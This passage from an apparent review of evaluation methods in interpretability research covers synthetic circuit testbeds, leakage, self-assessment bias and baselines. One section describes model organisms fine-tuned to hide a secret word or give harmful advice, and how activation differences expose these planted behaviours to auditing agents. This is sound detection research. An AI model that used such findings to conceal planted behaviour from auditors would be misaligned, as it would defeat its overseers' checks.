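The boundary is less clean under other tests. The strictness loss makes outside components irrelevant to differences between inputs, but they can still contribute a constant on which the output depends. In a network that subtracts the fraction of closing brackets from that of opening ones, setting the median outside component to zero changed the output on 75 per cent of inputs. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all outside components in the running-fraction network with their averages at once, almost no outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original, and only 84 per cent stayed within 0.25. They caution that replacing many activations at once can push any network into unfamiliar states,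 and that many researchers consider setting activations to zero unreliable. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the choice of replacement can reverse a ranking of methods.

Another side effect may unfairly disadvantage methods that depend on gradients. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the SIIT networks, possibly because training had continued until every swap worked. This could explain the poor results of two such methods, EAP and subnetwork probing. Stopping the training at several earlier points and rerunning EAP would help to test this. If EAP's score fell as the gradients shrank, while the circuit stayed equally well defined, the testbed would be partly responsible for EAP's poor results.

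*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* found that circuits in different SIIT networks have a recognizable signature. Its predictor was trained on 25 networks with known circuits and reached a median AUROC of 0.946 on 16 others. A version that could not pass information between connections still reached 0.926. Part of this signature may not be specific to SIIT, since important connections should have larger effects in any network. But the predictor may also have learned to recognize components whose effects SIIT has suppressed, and only a test on ordinarily trained networks could distinguish these explanations. The AUROC also overstates how well the predictor identifies circuits, because most connections are easy to exclude. When limited to the number of connections in the true circuit, the predictor had a median precision of 0.53 and a median recall of 0.46.

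### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Mueller and colleagues included both planted and natural circuits in MIB. They trained an SIIT network with six layers and four heads per layer on name completion, and ran the same methods on it and on language models. The table gives the AUROC for the planted circuit (higher is better) and the distance from the full model's behaviour for the language models (lower is better).

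| Method | Planted circuit | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Exact patching measures the effect that EAP only estimates. It was the best method on GPT-2 Small but did worse than random scores on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples for it because it is slow, and add that it tests each connection separately. Plain EAP, which came last in InterpBench, did slightly better than one version of EAP-IG on the planted circuit. The two measures also assess different properties, since a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without containing the planted connections. IFR's AUROC on the planted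 circuit was 0.71, level with a version of EAP-IG, so its result there did not predict its poor results on three of the four language models.

Later work relies mostly on one type of network or the other. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on MIB, which scored circuits by how well they preserve behaviour. Combining several methods worked well, as did filtering out components with unstable contributions. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used 16 InterpBench cases to compare a new method with EAP and EAP-IG. Missed connections made up 72 to 81 per cent of each method's errors. The new method made the same number of errors as EAP-IG on 11 of the 16 cases, so these cases do little to distinguish the two.

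InterpBench is also less varied than its size suggests. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* excluded 48 of InterpBench's networks because they had the same circuits as eight others. It tried to add 30 programs, but 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour. Which programs remain in such a collection therefore depends partly on how easily SIIT can train networks to implement them.

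*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 InterpBench circuits to test whether AI agents can explain what each component does. The circuits have only 1.94 components on average. The best agents assigned 79 per cent of components to the right category and described 83 per cent of the tasks correctly. Khan and colleagues preferred these circuits to famous ones in natural models, whose explanations an agent might remember. They also tried an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, and the best agent explained 8 of its 10 components correctly, which is encouraging but comes from a single circuit.

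### Checking for missing structure

An experimenter can compare summary statistics of a testbed with those of trained models, as Gupta and colleagues did with weights. Each complication needs its own statistic, since a realistic weight histogram doesn't show whether the testbed has attention sinks or backup behaviour. A mismatch shows that the testbed is missing something, but not whether the method under test depends on it.

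An experimenter can find out which complication breaks a method by adding complications to a compiled model one at a time. The changes should preserve the model's output, so that the original program still describes what the model computes.

| Complication | Statistic to compare | Way to add it to a compiled model |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Change in one component's contribution when another is removed | Normalize, with an extra coordinate that keeps all activations the same length |
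| Very large activations | Largest coordinate divided by the median | Write a large constant to a coordinate that no layer reads |
| Attention sinks | Average attention to the first token | Send half of a head's attention to the start token and double its output weights |
| Always-active latents | Share of latents active on most inputs | Add a varying signal that is present on every input and that no layer reads |
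| Interference weights | Strength of connections between unrelated features | Compress the activations so that directions overlap |
| Backup behaviour | Effect of removing several components together, minus the sum of their separate effects | Add a component that writes the answer only if the original has not |

An attention sink can be added to the running-fraction example without changing its output. At the third position, the head gives each selected token a third of its attention. If the start token takes half, each selected token gets a sixth. The start token's flag is 0, so the average falls from 1/3 to 1/6, and doubling the output weights restores it. Tracr has a separate coordinate for each position, so the attention weights can keep the start token's share at one half at every position.

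Lindner and colleagues' compressed sorting model kept its accuracy while its internal encoding changed, so an experimenter who compresses a model has to check every layer, not just the output. Adding a backup component changes which circuit counts as correct, so the experimenter has to decide in advance whether a method should report the backup.

Adding complications one at a time can miss their joint effects. For example, normalization alone can make a surviving component look like it is compensating for a lost one. Six complications give 64 combinations, which is few enough to test in models this small.

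### The case for clean testbeds

These experiments need a clean model to start from. If a method fails to find the running-fraction head in a plain Tracr model, the cause can't be normalization, overlapping features or backup behaviour, because the model has none of them. If it succeeds there and fails once the model has a sink, the sink is the cause. The same failure would be hard to trace in a language model, where all the complications occur together. Even Tracr and SIIT networks differ in many ways at once. ACDC usually scored higher on the Tracr versions of Gupta and colleagues' tasks, but that does not show which of the SIIT versions' features made them harder: the heads without a role, the denser weights or the small gradients.

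Researchers can also use clean models to find programming errors in a new tool before considering realism. Making the only available testbed as realistic as possible would lose these advantages and could make the known answer less certain. It would be better to build a series of networks that run the same program, from the plain compiled model to versions with several complications. If a method first fails when a particular complication is added, researchers would know to check for that complication in a language model before trusting the method there.

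## Leakage between building, tuning and testing a method

Even a testbed with every complication of a real network can give a misleading score if its answers influence how people build or tune the method. The fullest account of such leakage comes from other sciences, where researchers train machine-learning models and report how accurately they predict.

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gathered reviews of these errors and counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields. The published version (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) lowered the count to 294, also in 17 fields. The running list that the two keep online under the same title (Princeton University) had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. It gives 16 affected papers for a radiology review where the preprint had 62, and 22 for a computer-security review where the preprint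 had 30, which probably explains the drop from 329 to 294. None of these totals is an error rate, because the reviews are not a representative sample. Most reviewers also read only the papers, not the code, so they will have missed some cases. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that collected over 600 citations before anyone found the leak.

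### Eight types in three groups

Researchers normally fit a model to training data and measure its accuracy on separate test data. Four of Kapoor and Narayanan's eight types of leakage are failures to keep the two apart: having no test set, preprocessing both sets together, using both to choose the model's input variables, and having duplicates in both. For example, a researcher with few cases of a rare disease might copy those cases to balance the data before splitting it. Copies of the same patient's record can then end up in both sets, and the model scores well by recognising them.

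The second group contains a single type of leakage, in which the model uses variables it should not have. One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient was taking drugs for it. Kapoor and Narayanan do not subdivide this group because deciding which variables are legitimate requires knowledge of the subject.

In the last group, the test data do not represent the cases the study is asking about. They may be older than the training data when the aim is to predict the future, they may depend on the training data (as when both contain the same patients), or they may be a biased sample. For example, a study of autism diagnosis might leave out borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose. Earlier work did not call biased sampling leakage, but Kapoor and Narayanan include it because, like other leakage, it creates a misleading link between inputs and outcome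 and inflates the score.

### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed research on predicting civil wars to see how much leakage can matter. They started from 124 papers and kept the 12 that made such predictions, used a test set and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors, and those four were the only ones in which researchers claimed that complex models outperform logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four appeared in leading political science journals.

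The four papers are by Muchlinski and colleagues, Colaresi and Mahmood, Wang, and Kaufman and colleagues. The scores below are AUROCs for ranking cases of war above cases of peace, except in the last row, which gives accuracy.

| Paper | Complex model, reported | Complex model, corrected | Best logistic regression, reported | Best logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
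| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

Over 95 per cent of the values in Muchlinski and colleagues' test data were missing. They filled the gaps with a program that had access to the outcomes, including those in the test data, so the filled-in values partly encoded the answers. Colaresi and Mahmood, and then Wang, reused a dataset that Muchlinski's team had filled in, and so repeated the error. Kaufman and colleagues used variables that partly revealed the outcome, such as the number of civil wars in progress. After the correction, their best complex model did no better than the rule that a country is at war this year if it was at war last year, which is right 97.5 per cent of the time.

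Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the first error in a small simulation. Its one input variable comes from a bell curve, shifted up by 1 in cases of war, so no method can average more than about 69 per cent accuracy. They deleted some of the values and filled them in the way Muchlinski and colleagues had. The measured accuracy rose as they deleted more data.

### The same errors in interpretability

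Kapoor and Narayanan wrote about scientific claims that rest on a model's predictions. They explicitly left out research on new methods, which includes most work on interpretability testbeds, and their types of leakage don't all apply equally well to testbeds. An SAE is usually trained without labels, so information about the answer tends to reach it through the people who choose its settings.

Conjecture's team tuned an early SAE on the test itself, choosing its penalty by measuring similarity to the planted features. Drawing new samples would not have solved this, because a planted-feature generator can produce millions of new activations that all contain the same directions. A setting tuned to those directions therefore keeps its advantage. A separate test needs newly drawn directions, and preferably different frequencies and correlations.

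Fitting a normalization to all the data can leak information from the test set, but the effect is usually minor. If a researcher divides activations by their average length over a million tokens, each test token contributes about a millionth of that average. The leak could matter if there are only a few dozen prompts, or if the preprocessing used the labels, as it did in the civil-war data.

Choosing latents on the data used for scoring is potentially much worse, because an SAE has so many to choose from. Suppose none of its 73,728 latents is related to sentiment, and a researcher scores each one on the same 100 sentences, half positive and half negative. If the latents behave like independent coin flips, the best will typically get about 71 right, but only about 50 right on 100 new sentences. With 1,000 sentences, the best would still get about 57 per cent right. Choosing the latent on one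 set of sentences and scoring it on another removes this error.

Korznikov and colleagues raise a related problem that testing on new sentences does not fix. Among tens of thousands of directions, some will happen to correlate with a concept. Because this correlation is in the activations themselves, it persists on new data, even if the SAE has learned nothing about the concept.

Duplicates can arise when prompts come from templates. "Anna and Ben went to the shop" and "Clara and Dan went to the shop" are different strings, but they have the same structure, with the names in the same positions. If a researcher fills 15 templates with names to make 1,000 prompts and splits them at random, almost every test prompt will have dozens of near-copies in the training set. A method that learned only the positions would do well on this test set but not on a new template. Networks can be duplicated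 too, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* had to drop 48 InterpBench networks whose circuits matched those of eight others, because the same circuit might otherwise have appeared in both the training and test data for its predictor.

Samples can also depend on each other in less visible ways. Lubana and colleagues found that earlier tokens explain up to 80 per cent of an activation's variance, so a random split of tokens puts closely related activations on both sides and may leak information between them. Splitting by document is safer. How much any leak inflates scores probably depends on the method, since a probe with thousands of parameters can memorise a document's topic more easily than an SAE can exploit a few extra related tokens.

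Temporal leakage has become a practical problem now that language models are used to do interpretability research. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components of six circuits that human researchers had already explained. The agent ran its own experiments, making about 14 tool calls per component, and a second model compared the agent's explanations with the published ones. The agent seemed competitive with the experts, but Claude showed signs of having memorised at least one of the analyses and could guess others from superficial cues.

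The published explanations were also imperfect ground truth. One attention head in Pythia-160M was labelled a "previous-token head", but when Haklay and colleagues ran it on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time. They propose a score that doesn't need published explanations, based on whether components that supposedly share a function can replace one another.

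Khan and colleagues used InterpBench's circuits partly to avoid memorised answers, but InterpBench has been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on its programs. An advantage of synthetic testbeds is that an experimenter can write a new program, train a network to follow it and keep the answer private.

Biased sampling is also documented. The autism study lacked borderline cases, and the 21 programs that *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* could not add to InterpBench may likewise have been the harder examples.

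### Settings copied from the generator

The number of planted features and the average number active at once are part of the ground truth. A developer who sets an SAE's latent count and L0 to match them is using information that nobody has for a language model. Korznikov and colleagues did this in their main synthetic test, using 3,200 latents for 3,200 features and an L0 of 20, the true average.

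Whether this matters depends on whether a design succeeded or failed. Knowing the right settings could only have helped, so it can't explain why three of the four SAE designs still failed to recover most of the features, and it makes their failure more convincing. But TopK's success on equally common features might depend on the correct L0. Even that value was correct only on average, because the number of active features varied from sample to sample and fell between 16 and 24 in about two thirds of them.

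Other experiments show how much knowing the true L0 can help. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. With an L0 of 18 it still learned many correct latents, but with an L0 of 5 every latent mixed several features.

Training favours the mixed latents when L0 is too low. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true directions at the same L0. In a smaller test with five features and a true L0 of 2, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. Correcting L0 later may not fix this. SAEs that started with too high an L0 and came down to 11 learned the right features, but those that started too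 low never fully did.

Korznikov and colleagues' features were independent, so a wrong L0 might have hurt the results less in their simulation. They also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, where about 34 features are active on average, with L0 set to 20 and to 100. All four came closer to the true features at 100, even though 20 is nearer the true value. TopK's average best cosine similarity, for example, rose from 0.64 to 0.83. Scores from a benchmark that reports only one L0 can therefore depend as much on that choice as on the method.

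Chanin and Garriga-Alonso choose L0 without knowing its true value. Mixed latents contain parts of the same features, so their directions overlap more than those of correct latents. The method therefore averages the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions and picks the L0 at which this average is lowest. In the test with 50 features, that was the true value of 11. On Gemma-2-2B, the L0 chosen this way coincided with the best performance at detecting concepts from a few latents, and most SAEs in common use had a lower L0. Nobody knows the true L0 of Gemma-2-2B, so the Gemma result is only indirect support for the method.

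A fair synthetic test could give developers only the activations and let them estimate L0 in this way. Running the method again at half and double the true L0 would show how much of its score came from knowing that value. The test should withhold and vary the number of latents in the same way.

### Traces left by narrow fine-tuning

Researchers often make model organisms, which are language models with a planted behaviour, by fine-tuning (further training) an existing model on a small, specialised dataset until it states a false fact as true or gives harmful advice. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this training often leaves a clue to the behaviour that is easy to find, even on unrelated text.

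They examined 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had acquired a love of cats from lists of numbers. For each, they ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their activations,

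δ = average of (h_tuned − h_original)

at a middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens. They turned δ into words by inserting it into a prompt and recording the tokens the model then predicted. They also added a multiple of δ to the activations while the model was writing. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the predicted tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". The altered cat model answered a request for a joke about a barista with something about "cozy cat coffee".

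To measure how much this revealed, they gave the results to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to describe the fine-tuning. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right subject and 4 or more required specific details. For comparison, other agents could only chat with the two models.

| Agent's information | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
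|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every document in a narrow dataset concerns the same subject, so a model can lower its training loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's value. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tried. It improved predictions on unrelated text in two of the three, as expected if the constant signal was useful only for the narrow dataset. In the third, a Gemma model, replacing activations along other directions did similar damage, so the result is unclear.

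Like variance in simulated causal graphs, the trace is a side effect of how the experimenters made the data. Ordinary chat training on many subjects left little or no such trace. A method could therefore score well on these models by detecting a constant difference, but fail on a behaviour a model learned during broad training.

Whether the clue is illegitimate depends on the intended use, as it did for Kapoor and Narayanan's variables. An auditor who suspects that someone has fine-tuned a public model on a narrow dataset can fairly look for δ if the original model is available. But a method's success using δ is poor evidence that it would find an unwanted goal that emerged in ordinary training.

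The proposed remedy is to mix unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts. Even the smallest amount reduced the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2 in any setting. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. In one Qwen model, some relevant tokens remained at every ratio. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour, but say they can't be sure that this removes every artifact. Szablewski and colleagues found that detection depends strongly on the training recipe, which is another reason to test a method on several versions of the same behaviour.

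### What to disclose

None of the civil-war errors was visible in the text of the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet" of 21 questions, and found that it would have exposed the leak in all four cases. The answers can be wrong, and without the code nobody can check them, but a specific statement is easier to challenge than silence. For an interpretability evaluation, eight disclosures would cover the eight types:

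1. For a missing test set: which draws of the generator the developers used for tuning, and which they kept for the final score.
2. For joint preprocessing: which data determined every normalization or filter, and whether any step used the known answer.
3. For selection on the test data: how many latents, thresholds or components the developers considered, and which examples decided among them.
4. For duplicates: whether any template, program or circuit appears in both tuning and testing.
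5. For illegitimate information: every setting taken from the generator, with results at wrong values, and for planted behaviours, the fine-tuning data and how much unrelated text they contained.
6. For temporal leakage: the publication date of each answer and the training cutoff of any language model that helped to find it.
7. For dependent samples: the unit of the split, such as token, document, network or generator.
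8. For biased sampling: which networks, features or prompts the developers discarded, and why.

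## When the developers of a method also build its test

Most new methods are first tested by the people who invented them. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) examined 115 articles in two biostatistics journals, all of which tested statistical methods on data. Of these articles, 106 tested a method proposed in the same article, and 100 ran their tests only on simulated data. The people who chose the data generator, the rival methods and the score therefore usually had an interest in the result.

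### The self-assessment trap

Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011) named this problem in *The self-assessment trap*. They surveyed 57 computational biology papers whose authors had assessed their own methods, and found none that presented its method as good but not the best. Most of the papers that reported the best performance used only one or two metrics. When authors used more than two, most methods did not come first on all of them. Journals and referees add to the problem by requiring authors to compare a new method with existing ones, which makes the authors "judge, jury and executioner".

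The 2011 Simply Statistics blog post *The self-assessment trap* describes a meeting where several speakers presented programs for matching short DNA sequences to a genome. In every speaker's table, the speaker's own program came first and an existing one, Bowtie, came second, so the blogger could conclude only that Bowtie was the best.

Honest researchers can still make their own method look better than it is. Suppose five methods are equally good, and the developer of one compares them in ten independent settings. The developer's method has a 20 per cent chance of coming first in any given setting, but an 89 per cent chance of coming first in at least one. If the paper concentrates on that setting, perhaps because the journal requires short articles, the method will seem better than the others even though every number in the paper is true.

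Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, describe how developers look for a bug when their own method does badly but don't suspect one when a rival method does. Sauer (2025), in *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods*, adds that developers naturally run informal tests while they are still improving a method. If they reuse the same data in the published comparison, they have already fitted the method to the test data.

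Developers rarely admit to this pressure. Sauer found an exception in a preprint by the team that developed MBCdeg, a method for finding genes whose activity differs between groups. They wrote that they had claimed high performance because a new method "needs to have some merits in order to be accepted", but the published version omits this statement.

### Generators, metrics, tuning and silence

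Developers can favour their own method by building the generator around its assumptions, or by changing the generator after they see the results. They can also choose a metric that favours it. On SynthSAEBench, for example, matching-pursuit SAEs win on explained variance and Matryoshka SAEs win on F1 on the same data, so supporters of either could report only the metric on which theirs wins. Developers may tune their own method carefully and leave its rivals at their default settings. They can also omit the test conditions in which their method lost.

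Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, showed how much such choices can affect results. They invented AINET, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes that they expected to have no advantage. It modifies the elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the coefficients of weak predictors, by using a random forest to decide how much to shrink each one. They preregistered a simulation with 128 scenarios and measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). AINET performed almost exactly like the ordinary elastic net and no better than logistic regression.

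Pawel and colleagues then made AINET look superior in three steps. First, they changed the generator so that few variables mattered and one effect was non-linear. AINET now beat logistic regression when the data contained few positive cases per variable, but it still had little or no advantage over the elastic net, so they then dropped the elastic net from the comparison. Finally, they reported only the scenarios with few positive cases per variable.

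The authors could give a plausible excuse for each step. The remaining comparison methods still include both simple and flexible ones, journals ask for concise results, and AINET could be presented as a method for data with many variables. A reviewer might notice that the elastic net was missing, but would need to see the registered plan to know that the generator had changed. The example shows that researchers can make a worthless method win, but not how often this happens.

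### New methods under other people's tests

Buchka and colleagues looked for the effect in papers on methods for cleaning up raw measurements of DNA methylation, a chemical modification of DNA. They counted how often a new method beat an older one, both in the paper that introduced the new method and in later papers by people who had developed neither. The new method won 18 of 19 comparisons (95 per cent) in the introducing papers and 64 per cent of 77 comparisons in the later ones.

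The later figure is still above 50 per cent, so newer methods seem better on average, but they outperform older ones less often than their developers report. The count does not reflect how large the differences were, and the person extracting the results knew which papers had introduced the methods. Many comparisons share papers and methods, so Buchka and colleagues could not calculate ordinary confidence intervals.

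In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) investigated why results decline. For each of two tasks, they took two new methods, reproduced each paper's results, and then tested each method under the other paper's design. One task was finding subtypes of cancer in real molecular data, with the methods PINSPlus and NEMO. The table compares the designs of those two papers, including the settings for SNF, the only rival method that appeared in both.

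| | Design for PINSPlus | Design for NEMO |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer datasets | 34 | 10 |
| Rival methods | 3 | 9 |
| Outcomes used for scoring | Survival | Survival and up to six clinical variables |
| SNF: neighbours per patient | 20 | A tenth of the number of patients |
| SNF: most clusters considered | 5 | 15 |

All ten of NEMO's cancer types were among the 34, but the two teams had processed the data differently. Unusually, NEMO's authors had first built their test to compare existing methods and only later added NEMO's results. This gave them less freedom to adjust the test, but they could still develop NEMO knowing how those methods had performed.

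The second task, which used mainly simulated data, was to find genes whose activity differs between groups. MBCdeg was one of the two methods. Across both tasks, three of the four methods did worse under the rival design. Nießl and colleagues also changed the data, the competing methods and the scoring separately, and found that the change of data was the main cause of the worse results.

Four methods are too few to estimate how common this is, and a method can do worse in a new test even if its developers did nothing wrong. Nießl and colleagues point out that the original developers may be more skilled at using their method, or may have intended it for a different type of data. The work in the sampled papers may also have been unusually careful, since Nießl and colleagues included only papers whose public code reproduced the results.

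### SAE designs and their own generators

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observe that nearly all papers on SAE architectures include experiments on synthetic data, often from a generator made for that paper. In several cases, the generator has the property that the new design needs. For example, Hindupur and colleagues tested SpaDE on well-separated clusters, which suit its design.

Matryoshka SAEs (Bussmann et al., 2025) and matching-pursuit SAEs (Costa et al., 2025) are also designed to handle hierarchy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list both papers among those that studied hierarchy with their own synthetic set-ups. Yet matching-pursuit SAEs had poor feature scores on SynthSAEBench's hierarchy. So an SAE designed for hierarchy and tested on its developers' own hierarchical data won't necessarily learn good latents on someone else's.

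The match is less obvious for mutual feature regularization, a training method that Marks and colleagues proposed. It trains several SAEs together and rewards them for learning similar directions, because a direction that several SAEs find is more likely to be a true feature. This works best when the data have one fixed set of features that every SAE can learn. Marks and colleagues adapted an earlier generator with the stated aim of making its features learnable by SAEs, and they gave every SAE the correct number of latents and active features. In strictly hierarchical data, SAEs could instead agree because they had all absorbed the same parent features.

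Even on this favourable data, agreement between SAEs was imperfect evidence that a latent matched a planted feature. The correlation between a latent's similarity to its partner in another SAE and its similarity to a planted feature was 0.63. In some runs, about 15 latents per SAE had close partners in the other SAE but matched no planted feature well. Marks and colleagues noticed that these runs also had many inactive latents, so they added a rule that restarts training when this happens. They then used the same generator to show that the complete method recovers more features than the baseline. Sauer describes this kind of reuse, though Marks and colleagues treated the baseline fairly by giving it the same correct settings.

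The developers also tested the method on real data, where it lowered reconstruction error by up to 21 per cent on activations from GPT-2 Small and by up to 7 per cent on recordings of electrical activity in the brain. These results are separate evidence, but lower reconstruction error does not show that the latents are closer to the model's features.

A generator made for one paper is also hard for outsiders to check. As described in the paper, this one selects a single group of features for each sample and activates three features in it. But the paper also gives the number of active features as 36, which would require three from each of the 12 groups. The groups were supposed to add correlation, and the two versions produce very different correlations.

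No one seems to have systematically counted how often SAE designs match the generators used to test them. To find out, researchers could collect every paper from a fixed period that introduces an SAE design and tests it on synthetic data. One reader would see only the method descriptions and record which property of the data each method targets. Another would see only the generator descriptions and list the properties each generator builds into its data. The researchers would then compare the match rate within papers with the rate when each method is paired with a generator from a different paper. If 80 per cent matched within papers and 30 per cent across them, the difference would indicate how far developers fit their tests to their methods.

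The readers should also record the number of metrics, who tuned the competing methods, and whether the paper reports any setting in which the new method lost. Tracking each method's later performance, as Buchka and colleagues did, would show whether a close match goes with a larger decline. This would be difficult now because few people develop SAEs and many of the papers share authors.

### Reasons to let developers build tests

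Developers often understand the failure they want to fix better than anyone else. A method designed to prevent feature absorption needs a test with parent and child features, because a generator with independent features could not show whether it works. A test built for this purpose can legitimately show that the mechanism works when its assumption holds.

Lange and colleagues defend first tests on similar grounds, as exploration, which they consider just as valuable as confirmation. They object when researchers present exploratory results as if they had tested a hypothesis stated in advance. Only one of the 115 articles they surveyed stated any hypotheses explicitly. An SAE paper could avoid this problem by claiming that its design reduces absorption in strict hierarchies and leaving open whether the design is better in general.

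Some developers have also published evidence against their own earlier work, as Ng and Zhang did for GOLEM and Heimersheim did for the compressed-computation model. These cases show that people with a stake in a result can still correct it, but not how many others found a similar problem and didn't report it.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best evidence is for neutral comparison studies, which compare existing methods and are written by people who developed none of them. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2013) adds to the figures from Buchka and colleagues with a survey of papers on supervised classification. Papers that introduced a method were never negative about it, while pure comparisons did not always identify a best method. But such studies are scarce. Only 9 of the 115 articles surveyed by Lange and colleagues dealt exclusively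 with existing methods.

SynthSAEBench is nearly neutral, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not invent any of the five designs they compared, but they still had to decide how to run each one. They devised an extra loss term that reduces the number of permanently inactive latents in Matryoshka SAEs, and left early stopping out of matching pursuit because earlier work had not shown that it helps. Both decisions are reasonable, but a developer of matching pursuit might have made different ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built the generator around correlation and hierarchy, which they had studied before, so they were more neutral about the designs than about the test.

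Registering a design in advance lets readers compare the published study with the plan, although researchers can still change the design. For AINET, that comparison would reveal all three changes. Pawel and colleagues say there is evidence that registration works in other fields, but that its effect on simulation studies is unknown. A researcher can run a simulation many times, find a favourable version and then register it. This would be easy with SAEs, since a single graphics processor can train one in about six minutes on Marks and colleagues' data and in 15 to 20 minutes on SynthSAEBench.

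A held-out generator makes this harder, because someone else chooses its settings after the developers have submitted their method. Similarly, in the DREAM challenges in systems biology, which Stolovitzky helped to develop, the organisers fix the assessment and developers send in their entries. Pawel and colleagues also mention a 2020 study in which one research group simulated the data and another analysed it. Neither example measures how much bias the separation removes, but the indirect evidence is encouraging, since Nießl and colleagues found that the choice of data explained most of the decline in their experiment.

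Outside tuning has the least direct evidence to support it. An independent team could tune every method with the same number of training runs, and hide the methods' names from whoever analyses the results, as Sauer suggests. Both teams thought unequal tuning might explain their conflicting comparisons of SAEs and transcoders, which suggests that outside tuning could matter. But the people who know a method best often favour it, so a neutral team may tune it badly. Inviting each method's developers to tune their own entry, with the same limit on training runs, would avoid that problem.

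SAE researchers could also repeat Nießl and colleagues' experiment with existing generators, testing SpaDE on Marks and colleagues' sums of many features and mutual feature regularization on Hindupur and colleagues' separated clusters. Like Nießl and colleagues, they should fix the settings before looking at any scores. They should also ask each method's developers in advance whether the other team's data fall within the method's intended use. A poor result would then be harder to blame on an unfair test.

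## Trivial and random baselines as detectors

Researchers usually compare a new method with older ones, which can rank the methods but cannot show that any of them has the skill being tested. Showing that requires a negative control, a procedure known to lack the skill. If the control scores about as well as the method, the score is not evidence of the skill. *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?* (Petersen, 2024) explains this with a fertilizer trial, in which comparing two fertilizers can show which is better, but an unfertilized plot is needed to show whether either works.

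Controls differ in what they leave out. A trivial rule uses only one suspected regularity, as sortnregress does with variance. A random guess matches the size of a method's output but uses no information about the answer. A partly randomized method trains normally except for one crucial part, which stays random. Each can miss problems that another reveals. In the causal simulations of 2021, NOTEARS would have looked excellent next to a random graph, but sortnregress showed how little skill the task required.

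### One line of code

Anomaly detection is the task of finding unusual stretches in a series of measurements, such as a heartbeat or the load on a server. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, argued that most series in popular benchmarks from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and others have at least one of four flaws. One is triviality. If readings stay between 4 and 6 until one jumps to 40, the rule "flag anything above 20" does as well as any neural network. The other flaws are too many anomalies, wrong labels, and anomalies that tend to come near the end, as happens when a machine is recorded until it fails. A rule that always flags the last reading would exploit this last flaw.

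A data-mining blog post, *Serious issues with Time Series Anomaly Detection Research*, reports a rough estimate from a talk by Keogh that one line of code or a decades-old method can solve perhaps 90 per cent of the benchmark datasets. High scores on such data don't show that deep learning is needed, though deep models might still do better on harder data. Picking a threshold of 20 after seeing the label shows that the anomaly is easy to separate, but not that the rule would have found it without the label.

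*Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate* (2026) examined eight public benchmarks used to test models that look for changes in how channels relate. Wherever those relations changed, at least one channel also departed from its own normal history. These benchmarks therefore cannot show that a model needs to compare channels.

### Random graphs of the same size

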